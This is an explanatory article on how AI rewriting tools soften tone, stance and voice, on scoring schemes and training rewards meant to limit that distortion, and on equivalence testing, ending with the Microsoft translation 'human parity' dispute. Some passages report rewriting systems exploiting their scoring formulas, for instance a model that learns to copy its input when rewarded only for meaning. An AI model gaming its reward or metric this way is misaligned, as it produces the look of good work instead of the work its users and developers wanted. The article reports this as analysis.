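Retention = (correlation between the labels and the reader's estimates from polished messages) ÷ (correlation between the labels and the reader's estimates from original messages)

For toxicity, the reader's estimates correlated at 0.830 with the labels on the original messages. After Llama 3.1 8B polished the messages, the correlation fell to 0.345, so retention was 0.345 ÷ 0.830, or 42%. The correlation depends only on how the reader ranks the messages, so retention would stay at 100% if every message became milder but the ranking didn't change.

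The table shows the results for the request "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." The table also includes a control in which a program translated each message into German and back.

| Polished by | Words changed | Toxicity retained | Politeness retained | Topic retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Translation and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 98% |
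| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | 76% | 90% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 98% |

The researchers also tried other requests, for 14 combinations in all, including the translation. On average, for each additional tenth of the words changed, retention fell by 9.7 percentage points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for emotional intensity, and less than one for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic. A check of topic alone would therefore have found almost nothing wrong, even with Llama.

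For toxicity, changing a lot of words is not enough to cause the loss. The translation control changed nearly as many words as Qwen2.5 did but lost only a third as much, so which words a model changes must matter too. Llama removed swearing from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%, and these are among the clearest signs of anger. The control is less convincing for politeness, because the translation lost about as much as Qwen2.5 did. Some politeness may disappear in almost any paraphrase.

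The amount of editing is also a rough guide at best to how much a rewrite preserves. When the researchers asked Llama to preserve the writer's tone, it changed about as many words as it had without that instruction (37%), but retained 64% of the toxicity signal instead of 42%.

The most hostile messages changed the most. Llama made the most toxic fifth of messages seem 1.88 standard deviations milder, and the least toxic fifth only 0.16. People had rated one comment 0.17 for toxicity and another 0.89. The reader model scored the originals at 0.33 and 0.93, but the polished versions at 0.04 and 0.01, so the more hostile writer now seemed slightly milder than the other.

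### Can readers learn to allow for it?

A manager who knows an employee polishes every email with AI might learn to read "I have some concerns" as fury. This works if the AI softens messages predictably, but not if it turns mild annoyance and fury into the same sentence.

Chen and Chen trained a new reader on polished messages to find out how much a reader could learn. Its correlation with the toxicity labels was 0.533, compared with 0.345 for the original reader on the same messages and 0.830 for the original reader on unpolished ones. Retraining therefore recovered 39% of the loss for toxicity, and it recovered 54% for politeness. The researchers also tried an untrained language model as the reader. Telling it that AI had polished the message recovered only 6% of its loss on toxicity.

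They conclude that the rest of the signal is mostly gone, because messages with different degrees of hostility end up as nearly the same text. That is likely for some messages, but the 39% is a result for one type of model, trained once on at most 4,000 messages. A better model might detect differences that this one missed. A colleague could also use context that isn't in the text, such as what happened at yesterday's meeting.

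All of the readers in MEZZO were models, so the study can't show how much people would miss. In one experiment in *Lost Before Translation* (2026), human readers found emotional posts less genuine and felt less connected to them after AI had passed the posts on about 100 times. A single polish is a much milder treatment.

The polishing models were also small. The largest, Qwen3 14B, lost very little when asked to polish, so the Llama figures are a poor guide to what the best current models do. But the softening may not be limited to small models. *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (Maddox, 2026) describes a study at Warwick Business School in which a language model rephrased 50,000 tweets about climate change. The model weakened strong feelings, especially negative ones, even when the researchers asked it to preserve sentiment or focus on grammar. A more advanced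 model tended to do the same.

This softening is compatible with the MEZZO result that sentiment survives almost intact, because MEZZO recorded only whether a message was positive, negative or neutral. A furious tweet that becomes a disappointed one is still negative. The softening matters when someone needs to know how strong the feeling was. When the Warwick team used the rephrased tweets to repeat an earlier analysis of how the pandemic had affected sentiment, several relationships kept their direction but changed in strength.

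A text can take a firmer position in calmer language, as the heavy edit of the rota message does. Softer feelings are therefore also compatible with the more extreme opinions that Röttger and colleagues found.

### When the sender wants the hostility removed

Chen and Chen count any loss of hostility as a loss of information, which it is for the reader. But people often have AI polish an angry email because they don't want to sound angry, and a change the author asked for isn't a distortion. Chen and Chen acknowledge that polishing can give senders some privacy about their feelings.

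Whether the loss harms anyone else depends on what the reader needs to know. In one simulation, half of the senders polished their messages with Llama, and a program then tried to identify the most hostile tenth of all senders. It found 73% of the most hostile senders who had written without help, but only 6% of those who had used Llama. That is a serious failure if the aim is to find people who may be dangerous, but a moderator trying to protect recipients from abuse may not need to review a message that no longer insults anyone.

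Comparing the requests helps to separate wanted changes from unwanted ones. When the researchers asked for a more professional message, Llama retained only 28% of the toxicity signal and 42% of the politeness signal, which many senders would consider a success. The request to preserve the writer's "exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity" gives the clearest evidence of distortion, because the sender plainly wants these kept. Llama still lost 36% of the toxicity signal, 26% of the politeness signal and 18% of the distress signal. Qwen3 14B lost almost nothing, but it changed only 2% of the words, so a sender who also wanted better prose would have seen little improvement.

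## Attempts to raise quality with less distortion

Most attempts to make rewriting systems distort text less use a score that combines preservation and quality, because a program needs a single number to decide which of two rewrites is better. The formula matters a lot, because a system trained or selected on the score will exploit anything the formula leaves out.

### Combining two scores in one

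Suppose an evaluator scores three versions of the rota message for preservation and improvement, each from 0 to 100. The geometric mean of the two scores is the square root of their product, so it ranks the versions in the same order as the product does.

| Version | Preservation | Improvement | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Light edit ("short-staffed") | 95 | 30 | 62.5 | 53.4 | 30 |
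| Heavy edit | 45 | 70 | 57.5 | 56.1 | 45 |

The average, which gives the same ranking as a sum, puts the light edit first. The other two rules put the heavy edit first, even though it scores less than half for preservation. The minimum is less strict than it sounds because it counts only the lower score, which for the light edit is improvement. The light edit's preservation score could fall from 95 to 30 without changing its minimum.

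A sum is easy to exploit by copying. Tadimeti and colleagues had an AI judge rate rewrites from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including similarity of meaning and novelty, and added up the ratings. An exact copy of a fluent text would presumably get full marks for everything except novelty, which gives at least 21 out of 25. The small Microsoft model they started with scored 21.66. After they trained it on about 93,000 rewrites by GPT-5-Chat, it scored 22.09. That small gain hides two larger changes: the ratings for meaning, tone and avoiding invented content rose by 1.08 points in total, while novelty fell by 0.67. (GPT-5-Chat was also the judge, so it was rating a model that had learned to imitate it.)

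Combining scores with a geometric mean keeps a system from scoring well by copying the input, because a copy scores zero for improvement. According to *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation* (2019), its appeal is that the same percentage change has the same effect in any of the scores. But when one score is very low, a tiny gain in it can outweigh a large loss in another. Thillainathan and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine automatic scores for meaning and for closeness to the target author's style. GPT-5.1 scored 0.81 for meaning and 0.08 for style, while another system, ASTRAPOP, scored 0.63 and 0.17. ASTRAPOP had the higher combined score, 0.29 to 0.20, although human raters had ranked it last of five systems for preserving meaning.

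Evaluators can avoid such trades by setting a separate pass mark for each quality. *PersonaFactory* (2026) describes a system that rewrites people's chatbot messages in the styles of invented users. An AI judge rated about 597,000 rewritten messages and found that 96.6% kept the intent, 67.1% had the right style, and 64.9% did both. Averaging the first two rates would have given 82%. In the rota example, a pass mark of 80 for preservation would rule out the heavy edit, however well it reads. But a system gets no credit for scoring above a pass mark, and a change that the preservation score misses can still pass.

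### Choosing the least distorting version

Röttger and colleagues tried to reduce AI assistance's tendency to make writers seem more politically extreme. In their Study 3, 769 writers each received three AI paragraphs, one produced in the usual way and one with each of two remedies, and 2,543 readers rated the results. The AI always worked from the writer's list of reasons, so the study didn't test how AI rewrites a finished draft.

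The first remedy was a 113-word instruction. It told the model that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asked it not to distort the writer's stance. Without the instruction, AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. With it, the figure was 6.2. The p-value was 0.08, so the instruction may have helped slightly or not at all. (Asking models to preserve an author's voice also removed only part of the change in van Nuenen's study.)

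The second remedy was to have the AI write ten candidate paragraphs for each proposal and use a program to choose the one whose predicted extremity was closest to the writer's. To make the predictions, the researchers trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on reader ratings from their first study. One predicts what stance readers will see in an AI paragraph. The other uses the writer's list of reasons to predict what stance readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph.

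Extremity here means distance from 50, the neutral point. Suppose readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70. A candidate at 78 is 8 points too extreme, and one at 62 is 8 points too moderate. The program multiplies the gap by 0.688 if the candidate is too extreme and by 0.448 if it is too moderate, the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of change. The penalties are about 5.5 and 3.6, so the program picks the candidate at 62.

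A candidate at 30 would get no penalty, even though it argues for the other side, because it is also 20 points from neutral. This probably happened rarely, since all the candidates came from the writer's own reasons, but a safer formula would penalise it. The predictions also missed readers' average ratings by 6.15 points for AI paragraphs and 9.28 for the writers' own, which is about as large as the distortion. Errors like these can cancel out over hundreds of paragraphs, but they may leave an individual writer no better represented than before.

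On average, though, the method reduced the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. It also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, from 58.9% of the time to 48.8%.

### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Röttger and colleagues think the fall in preference has to do with how readers form impressions. Across the paragraphs, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Choosing less extreme paragraphs therefore also reduced changes that writers had welcomed. The gain in apparent confidence shrank by 27.3%, in clarity by 26.9% and in apparent knowledge by 16.7%. In general, gains shrank more for impressions that were more closely correlated with extremity.

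This explanation is plausible, because readers will often assume that a paragraph that states its point plainly and gives strong reasons for it comes from someone with strong views. If they always did, no system could make a writer much clearer without also making the writer seem more extreme.

But the correlations are too weak to show that. Extremity accounts for only about 27% of the variation in clarity, so there must be plenty of clear, moderate paragraphs. The remedy also removed more than half of the extra extremity but only about a quarter of the extra clarity. And the program chose candidates by predicted stance alone, so if the more moderate ones happened to be vaguer, it had no way to avoid the vague ones. The obvious next step is to train a third model to predict clarity, then pick the clearest candidate among those with about the right stance.

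Some of the lost preference may also be unrelated to extremity. The researchers asked the AI for five candidate paragraphs at a time, and a model may write each paragraph less well when it writes five at once. A control group that received one of the ten candidates at random would show how much this mattered.

Study 3 shows how much distortion came with one method of raising quality, used on lists of reasons with models from 2025. The trade-off seems real, but a better method could probably make it smaller.

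### Correcting mistakes and leaving the rest alone

Researchers in automatic grammar correction have dealt with unwanted changes for much longer. In what they call minimal editing, a system should correct clear errors and leave everything else unchanged, including clumsy sentences.

To score a system, a program lists every edit it made and compares the list with a human annotator's. Precision is the share of the system's edits that the annotator also made. Recall is the share of the annotator's edits that the system made. The usual summary is F0.5, which gives precision more weight:

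F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

Suppose a text contains ten errors. A cautious system corrects five of them and changes nothing else, so its precision is 100% and its recall 50%. A thorough system corrects all ten but also makes ten needless changes, so its precision is 50% and its recall 100%. F1, which weights precision and recall equally, is 0.67 for both systems. F0.5, which gives precision more weight, is 0.83 for the cautious system and 0.56 for the thorough one. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) justifies the extra weight on the grounds that suggesting a wrong change is considered worse than missing an error. Most authors would probably agree, at least about grammar, because a needless edit can alter what they wrote, while a missed comma leaves the text as it was. A system can't score well by making no edits, because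 its recall would be zero.

Language models tend to catch many errors but also make many needless edits. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, tested seven models on essays by learners and students of English. When the models were simply asked to fix all the errors, recall was high but precision was often below 45%. Karpo and Chernodub then told the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase. For the small open model Qwen3 8B, precision rose from 45.3% to 56.4%, but recall fell from 46.9% to 27.6%. Its F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight than recall, rose slightly from 45.6 to 46.7, whereas F1, which weights them equally, would have dropped from 46.1 to 37.0. Whether the instruction helped therefore depends on how much worse a needless edit is than a missed error.

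Karpo and Chernodub also found, unexpectedly, that models edit less when they receive many sentences at once. Qwen3 left 44% of sentences untouched when it got them one at a time and 81% in batches of 120. An automatic fluency score fell almost steadily as the batches grew, because the models left more awkward phrasing in place.

Their best result, an F0.5 of 78.3, came from Gemini 3.1 Pro with a carefully refined prompt and batches of 15 sentences. That is just below the 78.7 of the best single model trained specifically for the task. Gemini's precision was 82.3%, so nearly a fifth of its edits didn't match the annotators', though some of those may have been good corrections that the annotators hadn't thought of. The implied recall is about 66%, meaning Gemini left about a third of the errors in place.

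Over-editing is a bigger problem in texts with few mistakes, because a model has less to correct but can do just as much damage. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a set of web texts with few errors, and only about 20% of its edits were right. They then had the model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in all eight versions. They reasoned that needless edits should vary more, since there are many ways to rephrase a sentence but few ways to fix a missing article. Precision rose to 38%, but recall fell from 62% to 33%. On a test that also rewards more fluent phrasing, the method brought little or no benefit to two of the three models, and F0.5 went down.

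Voting can't remove a distortion that a model makes every time. If a model always changes "may" to "will", the change will get all eight votes. F0.5 also penalizes every needless edit equally, so changing "may" to "will" lowers the score no more than adding an unnecessary comma.

*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) makes a model overcorrect on purpose so that it catches more errors, then removes the bad edits in a second step. When the researchers used GPT models for the second step, recall rose but precision fell, so using a language model to clean up over-editing can reintroduce it.

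### Approving one change at a time

Like a human editor, software can mark each change separately and leave the decision to the author. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), writers consistently described being able to accept, reject or modify suggestions as non-negotiable. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) describes InkSync, an editor that proposes individual edits inside the document and warns about possible factual errors. InkSync reduced such errors compared with an ordinary chat window.

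Separate approval only helps if writers consider each change, and accepting one often takes just a click. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed readily accepted suggestions they loosely agreed with, often whether or not these matched their exact thoughts or voice. Some praised a suggestion's phrasing regardless of the opinion it expressed. Small changes approved one at a time can also add up to a change the author would have rejected as a whole, as with the three hedges in the rota message.

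In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) measured how writers feel about text they have approved sentence by sentence. Their 176 participants could ask for a suggested next sentence, then accept or ignore it. With suggestions, participants' sense that the text was their own was 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a 7-point scale than when writing alone. The writing took less effort, and its quality was broadly similar, though slightly lower with one of the two kinds of suggestion.

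Everyone wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with it, so the type of document could explain some of the difference. People may feel less attached to a cover letter than to an email, for example. The suggestions also added new sentences, and an author might feel differently about approved corrections to an existing draft.

*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes an interface that makes suggestions harder to approve. It highlights words that may need changing and gives a hint when the writer points at one, but the writer has to make the edit. In one example, the writer sees the hint "is", likes its direction, and types "describes" instead. This should make it much harder to accept a distortion without noticing, but the writer loses much of the convenience that makes AI editing attractive.

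### Using the author's earlier texts

A system could also learn an author's voice from their earlier writing. Half of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues received suggestions based on a short sample of their own writing. This raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points, up to half of the drop caused by AI assistance. But they also used more of the AI's text, by about five percentage points, so their sense of ownership rose even though they had written less of the text themselves.

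Feeling that a text is one's own is also different from sounding like oneself. *Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) tested voice more directly, using about 36 scientific papers by one researcher, some with co-authors. Three language models paraphrased 487 paragraphs from the papers. Chakravorty then trained small models to turn the paraphrases back into the originals, hoping they would learn to do the same for any AI-edited text.

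They mostly learned to make the text sound less like AI. On a scale from 0 (human) to 10 (AI), five AI judges gave the paraphrases an average of 6.9, the restored versions 5.3 and the researcher's own paragraphs 3.5. The restored versions stayed close in content to the paraphrases. But a program trained to distinguish the researcher's writing from the paraphrases gave the restored versions a 51% to 53% probability of being the researcher's, barely above even. A second measure of style showed no improvement, but it depended mainly on paragraph length and would have missed most changes of voice.

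This authorship probability had a 40% weight in the study's overall score. The models still scored about 0.69 out of 1, because they did well on content and removed many typical AI phrases. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the models had largely recovered the author's voice.

The study didn't measure whether this made the text less clear or fluent. At least the smallest model also lost content, leaving out the last two sentences of one demonstration text. With only one author, it is also hard to know how well the method would work for someone whose style is more distinctive than a scientific paper usually allows.

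Authors can instead try to restore their voice by editing the AI draft by hand, but in the experiment by Baumler and colleagues, the edited drafts were still less varied in style than texts people had written without AI.

### Rewarding preservation during training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can include preservation of the original text in that score. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) rewards a model for making an argument more appropriate and for keeping its content. The weights on these two rewards determine how much content a rewrite can lose in exchange for a more acceptable tone.

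To test what happens without one of the two parts, Thillainathan and colleagues trained AuthorMix with three different rewards and compared the results on two target authors.

| Reward | Movement towards the target style | Embedding similarity to the source text |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Style only | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Both (geometric mean) | 0.15 | 0.88 |

When rewarded only for meaning, the system learned to copy its input. Rewarding both meaning and style produced more of the target style than rewarding style alone. The researchers suggest that without a reward for meaning, the system drifted into poor rewrites that didn't resemble the target author either. Two authors are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that preserving meaning doesn't always weaken the target style.

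The combined reward didn't seem to make the writing less fluent. Human raters judged 89% of AuthorMix's rewrites fluent, compared with 77% of GPT-5.1's, and the two preserved meaning about equally well. The drawback was that AuthorMix sometimes changed too little. For example, it reproduced a passage of Lewis Carroll's verse almost word for word, which scored 0.95 for meaning and zero for style.

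A reward can protect only the meaning that its score recognises, and judging whether the score is right takes some care. In one rewrite, "that night in the berceau" became "that night in the cradle", and the meaning score dropped to 0.03. The low score was correct, because the sentence comes from Charlotte Brontë's *Villette*, where the berceau is an arbour in a school garden. Thillainathan and colleagues describe this as a synonym being scored too low, since *berceau* is French for "cradle".

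## Why a non-significant difference does not show equivalence

A study that is too small or too noisy can miss a real change. So if researchers compare a rewrite with its source text and find no significant difference in how confident the author seems, they can't conclude that the rewrite kept the author's level of confidence.

### How a weak study finds "no difference"

A large p-value means the data fit the assumption of no difference. But they may fit other assumptions just as well, including that the rewrite makes the author sound noticeably more certain.

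Suppose the heavy edit of the rota message makes the employee sound more confident by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). An evaluator shows the source text to ten people and the edit to ten others, and asks each how sure the employee seems. The difference would be non-significant in about 81% of such studies. With 64 readers per version, it would still be non-significant in a fifth of studies, and with 200, in almost none.

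Noisy ratings, like small samples, make real differences easier to miss. If readers rush or interpret the question differently, their scores may scatter twice as widely. The same change in confidence then has a d of only 0.25, and a study with 64 readers per version misses it about 71% of the time. Raters agree so little about voice that it is especially easy to find no significant difference in it.

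Treating a non-significant difference as equivalence creates a bad incentive. Someone who wants to report that a rewriting tool changes nothing has the best chance if they recruit few readers and ask them a vague question.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant difference for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them drew that conclusion from a non-significant result.

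### Two one-sided tests

To show that two texts are equivalent, an evaluator has to assume they differ until the data show otherwise. The evaluator first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would still count as "the same", and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The margin can't be zero. *Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero without measuring the entire population.

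The method comes from drug research, where a company may need to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. Donald Schuirmann described the standard version, the two one-sided tests procedure, in 1987. Lakens later wrote a guide to it for psychologists.

The procedure needs three numbers. D is the observed difference, the rewrite's average score minus the source text's. Δ is the margin. SE is the standard error of D, which measures how much D would typically vary if someone repeated the study. The evaluator calculates:

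t_L = (D + Δ) ÷ SE

t_U = (D − Δ) ÷ SE

In a large study, a t_L of at least 1.645 rules out a true difference of −Δ or lower, with a 5% risk of error. A t_U of −1.645 or lower rules out a true difference of +Δ or higher. The evaluator can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

An easier way to run the two tests is to calculate a 90% confidence interval, D ± 1.645 × SE, and check whether all of it lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% rather than the usual 95% because it leaves 5% on each side, which matches the two tests. The true difference can't be both above +Δ and below −Δ, so the risk of wrongly claiming equivalence stays at 5% or less. Some guides are stricter. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, tells computer scientists to use a 95% interval when they claim that a new method performs the same as an old one.

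Sometimes it only matters whether the rewrite is worse than the source text. If readers find the rewrite clearer, for example, the difference is not a problem. A non-inferiority test therefore uses only the lower test, and a positive result means that the rewrite is not worse by more than the margin.

With these tests, a small or noisy study usually fails to show equivalence because its interval is wide, so weak evidence no longer counts in the tool's favour.

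### Three results from a study of AI-assisted news

In *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News*, Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues (2026) followed up their non-significant results with equivalence tests. In May 2024, they randomly assigned 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland to read excerpts from one of three kinds of article about Swiss politics. The first group read journalists' original articles. The second read versions that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten under instructions not to omit any information. The third read new articles that GPT-4 Turbo had generated from only the originals' headlines and opening lines.

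Participants rated the excerpts before learning how they had been produced. Afterwards, they said how willing they would be to read AI-generated news in future. All the scales ran from 1 to 5, and the margin was 0.20 points. The table compares three results with those for the journalists' own articles. (I have worked out the p-values and intervals from the published differences and standard errors.)

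| Result | Difference | Standard error | Ordinary p-value | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the rewritten articles | −0.014 | 0.060 | 0.82 | −0.113 to 0.085 | Yes |
| Willingness to read AI news, after rewritten articles | 0.010 | 0.124 | 0.94 | −0.194 to 0.214 | No |
| Willingness to read AI news, after generated articles | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.20 | −0.045 to 0.373 | No |

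None of the differences is significant, but only the credibility result shows equivalence. For credibility, t_L = (−0.014 + 0.20) ÷ 0.060 = 3.1 and t_U = (−0.014 − 0.20) ÷ 0.060 = −3.6, so both tests pass easily.

Among people who had read rewritten articles, the difference in willingness to read AI news was even closer to zero, with a p-value of 0.94, but this does not show equivalence. Answers to this question varied about twice as much, which doubled the standard error. The lower test just succeeds, with a t_L of 1.69, but the upper test fails, with a t_U of −1.53, so the true difference could be slightly larger than the margin.

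For generated articles, the data neither establish equivalence nor rule it out, because the true difference could be zero or nearly twice the margin. They do support the one-sided claim that reading generated articles did not make people less willing to read AI news by more than the margin, since the whole interval lies above −0.20.

These two results on willingness also show why researchers shouldn't argue for equivalence from a study's power, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Researchers used to reason that if a study had a 90% chance of detecting a d of 0.3 and found nothing significant, any real effect was probably smaller than 0.3. Harms and Lakens no longer recommend this because equivalence tests work better. The two results have almost the same standard error, and therefore almost the same power, even though one estimate is close to zero and the other is close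 to the margin.

Gilardi and colleagues correctly claimed equivalence only for perceived quality, because all 12 of their quality comparisons passed the equivalence test and all three comparisons of future willingness failed it.

However, equivalent credibility ratings don't show that the articles had equivalent content. Participants saw only one version of each article, so they couldn't notice what GPT-4 Turbo had changed. The generated articles also passed the test for credibility, yet one of them, about cheaper bus passes for young people, cites a survey of users and begins to quote a user. Neither the survey nor the quote was in the headline or opening lines that the model had received.

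### When a difference is significant but too small to matter

A difference can be statistically significant and still lie inside the equivalence margin. In Röttger and colleagues' trust game, readers could send a writer up to 20p. Where AI assistance had barely changed the impression a writer made, readers sent the AI-assisted writer 0.58p more on average (p = 0.039). These figures imply a 90% confidence interval of about 0.1p to 1.0p. If we treated any difference under 2p as too small to matter, the two amounts would be both significantly different and equivalent.

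An ordinary test and an equivalence test can both be significant, because the first rules out a difference of zero and the second rules out a difference of 2p or more. Very large studies will often produce both results.

A difference can also be significant and too large for equivalence. When Gilardi and colleagues told participants that AI had helped write the articles they were given, those participants were 0.57 points more willing to continue reading than people who had read the journalists' versions. The 90% interval, 0.37 to 0.77, lies entirely above the margin.

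### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis can estimate how likely it is that a difference is small enough to ignore, which an equivalence test doesn't do. The researcher starts with a prior, a description of how plausible each possible difference seemed before the study, and updates it with the data.

If every difference is assumed equally plausible beforehand, the news study gives a 99.9% probability that the difference in credibility between rewritten and original articles is within 0.20 points. For willingness to read AI news, the probability of a difference that small is 89% after rewritten articles and 61% after generated ones. These probabilities show more clearly than two failed tests that the result for rewritten articles came close to passing, while the result for generated articles remains uncertain.

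A Bayes factor instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It depends heavily on the alternative to "no difference". For the difference of 0.010 in willingness, if the alternative is that differences are typically around 0.2 points, the data favour no difference by a factor of only 1.9. If the alternative is that they are typically around 1 point, the factor is about 8, because the data fit such large differences badly. A researcher who reports a Bayes factor in favour of "no difference" therefore needs to justify the alternative.

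### How many ratings it takes

Suppose each reader rates both the source text and the rewrite, and the two are in truth equally good. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, a study needs about this many pairs of ratings:

n = (2.927 × s ÷ Δ)²

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between each reader's two ratings. The 2.927 is 1.645, for the 5% error rate of each test, plus 1.282, for the 10% chance of failure allowed on each side.

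With an s of 1 point and a margin of 0.2, the formula gives 215 pairs. Halving the margin to 0.1 quadruples this to 857. For the 0.2 margin, Lakens gives 429 readers per version when different people rate each version and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point.

Pairing helps most when readers who rate the source text highly also rate the rewrite highly. If each version's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the two sets correlate at 0.5, s is 1. If they correlate at 0.8, s falls to 0.63 and 86 pairs are enough. The drawback of any side-by-side rating is that most real readers see only one version.

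Showing equivalence takes a larger study when the rewrite differs slightly from its source. If the true difference is 0.1 and the margin is 0.2, the number of pairs needed rises from 215 to about 620. If the true difference equals the margin, the test is designed to show equivalence no more than 5% of the time, however large the study.

The pairs also have to be independent. Krishnamachari warns against pseudoreplication, counting related observations as if they were separate. When five people rate the same 43 rewrites, they produce 215 pairs from only 43 texts. If the aim is to learn how a system treats texts in general, the number of texts matters most.

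Many comparisons of rewriting systems are small by this standard. The human evaluation of AuthorMix used 50 sentences, which is enough to reliably show equivalence only if the margin is at least 0.41 standard deviations of the differences. AuthorMix's meaning scores did not differ significantly from GPT-5.1's, but with so few sentences, this is weak evidence that the two preserve meaning equally well.

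### What three published results support

Abdulhai and colleagues call it a paradox that heavy AI users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, yet were as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. The comparison involved 71 people, and a study of that size can reliably detect a difference only if d is about 0.7 or more, which is close to a large effect. Even if average satisfaction had been identical, the 90% interval for d would have run from about −0.41 to 0.41.

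The study could easily have missed a real loss of satisfaction. The drop in creativity had a d of about 0.52, just above the roughly 0.49 needed for significance. The study could therefore have reported a drop in satisfaction almost that large as "similar" satisfaction. The data do rule out a drop as large as the one in voice, where d was about 1.4. But they can't show that people were equally happy with essays that sounded less like them, so there may be no paradox to explain.

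Röttger and colleagues' test of warnings, which found no significant effect, has a similar problem. Writers who saw no warning preferred the AI's paragraph 57.8% of the time. Each group had only about 170 writers, who made three choices each. If a warned group had preferred the AI's paragraph exactly as often, the 95% interval for the difference would have extended about 6 points either way, assuming that each writer's three choices were unrelated, or about 11 points if each writer made the same choice all three times.

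A warning that reduced the preference from 58% to 53% could easily have gone undetected. The data show only that these particular pop-ups probably didn't have a very large effect. Röttger and colleagues go further and take the result to suggest that measures aimed at users can't stop unwelcome distortions from spreading. But a pop-up takes almost no effort to add, so a developer might well want one that had a small effect.

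By contrast, the results for the instruction to preserve the writer's stance point towards a benefit. Writers seemed 6.2 points more extreme with the instruction and 7.4 points more extreme without it. The p-value of 0.08 implies a standard error of about 0.7 and a 95% interval from a reduction of 2.5 points to an increase of 0.1.

The interval only just includes zero and extends to removing a third of the distortion, so it does not establish Röttger and colleagues' conclusion that the instruction was ineffective. To show that the instruction made no meaningful difference, they would have needed an equivalence margin of more than 2.3 points, nearly a third of the distortion they were trying to remove. The result is better evidence of a modest benefit than of no benefit, though it isn't strong evidence of either.

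### "Human parity" in machine translation

Machine translation researchers have already had a public dispute over this mistake. In March 2018, a team at Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) first defines human parity as a bilingual person judging a human translation and a machine translation to be equivalent in quality. It then replaces this with a statistical definition, under which a machine achieves parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between its scores and those of human translators.

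By that definition, testing fewer sentences makes human parity easier to achieve, and almost any system would achieve it on a test of three.

The team was careful with other parts of the evaluation. Bilingual raters saw a Chinese sentence with one translation and rated on a slider from 0 to 100 how accurately the translation conveyed the sentence's meaning. The team included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters. They also stated that parity didn't mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

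The first problem critics found was in the test sentences. About half came from Chinese news. The rest came from English news that people had translated into Chinese for the test, so the system was translating it back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more explicit than original text, which makes it easier to translate. In *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019) checked 30 Chinese-to-English entries in two annual translation competitions and found that 93% scored higher on translated text.

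Graham and colleagues then split Microsoft's published ratings by the original language of the text. The table compares the system that scored highest overall with the new human translations Microsoft had commissioned.

| Original language | Sentences | Human translation | Microsoft's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 92 | 67.1 | 64.3 |
| English | 89 | 70.0 | 73.8 |
| Both together | 181 | 68.5 | 69.0 |

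The human translators did better on text originally written in Chinese, which is what people normally want a Chinese-to-English system to translate, while the machine did better on text originally written in English. Combining the two kinds of text largely cancelled out these differences, so the scores looked nearly equal.

The sample was also much smaller than it seemed. Hassan and colleagues reported at least 1,827 ratings per system, but Graham and colleagues found that that count included the quality checks and many repeated ratings of the same translations. Without the checks, there were about 1,629 ratings of only 181 sentences. According to the sample-size formula, the 92 sentences from Chinese news were enough to reliably show equivalence only with a margin of at least 0.31 standard deviations of the differences between paired sentence scores.

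Two other teams repeated the evaluation in 2018, using only text originally written in Chinese. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) had people judge the sentences in their original order and concluded that the system had not reached human parity. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) compared ratings of single sentences with ratings of whole documents. Raters preferred the human translations more strongly when they saw whole documents, because some errors are hard or impossible to spot in one sentence. For example, a translation might use two different names for the same organisation, each of which looks fine alone. Studies of rewriting that show raters isolated sentences, as the AuthorMix evaluation did, could miss the same kind of error.

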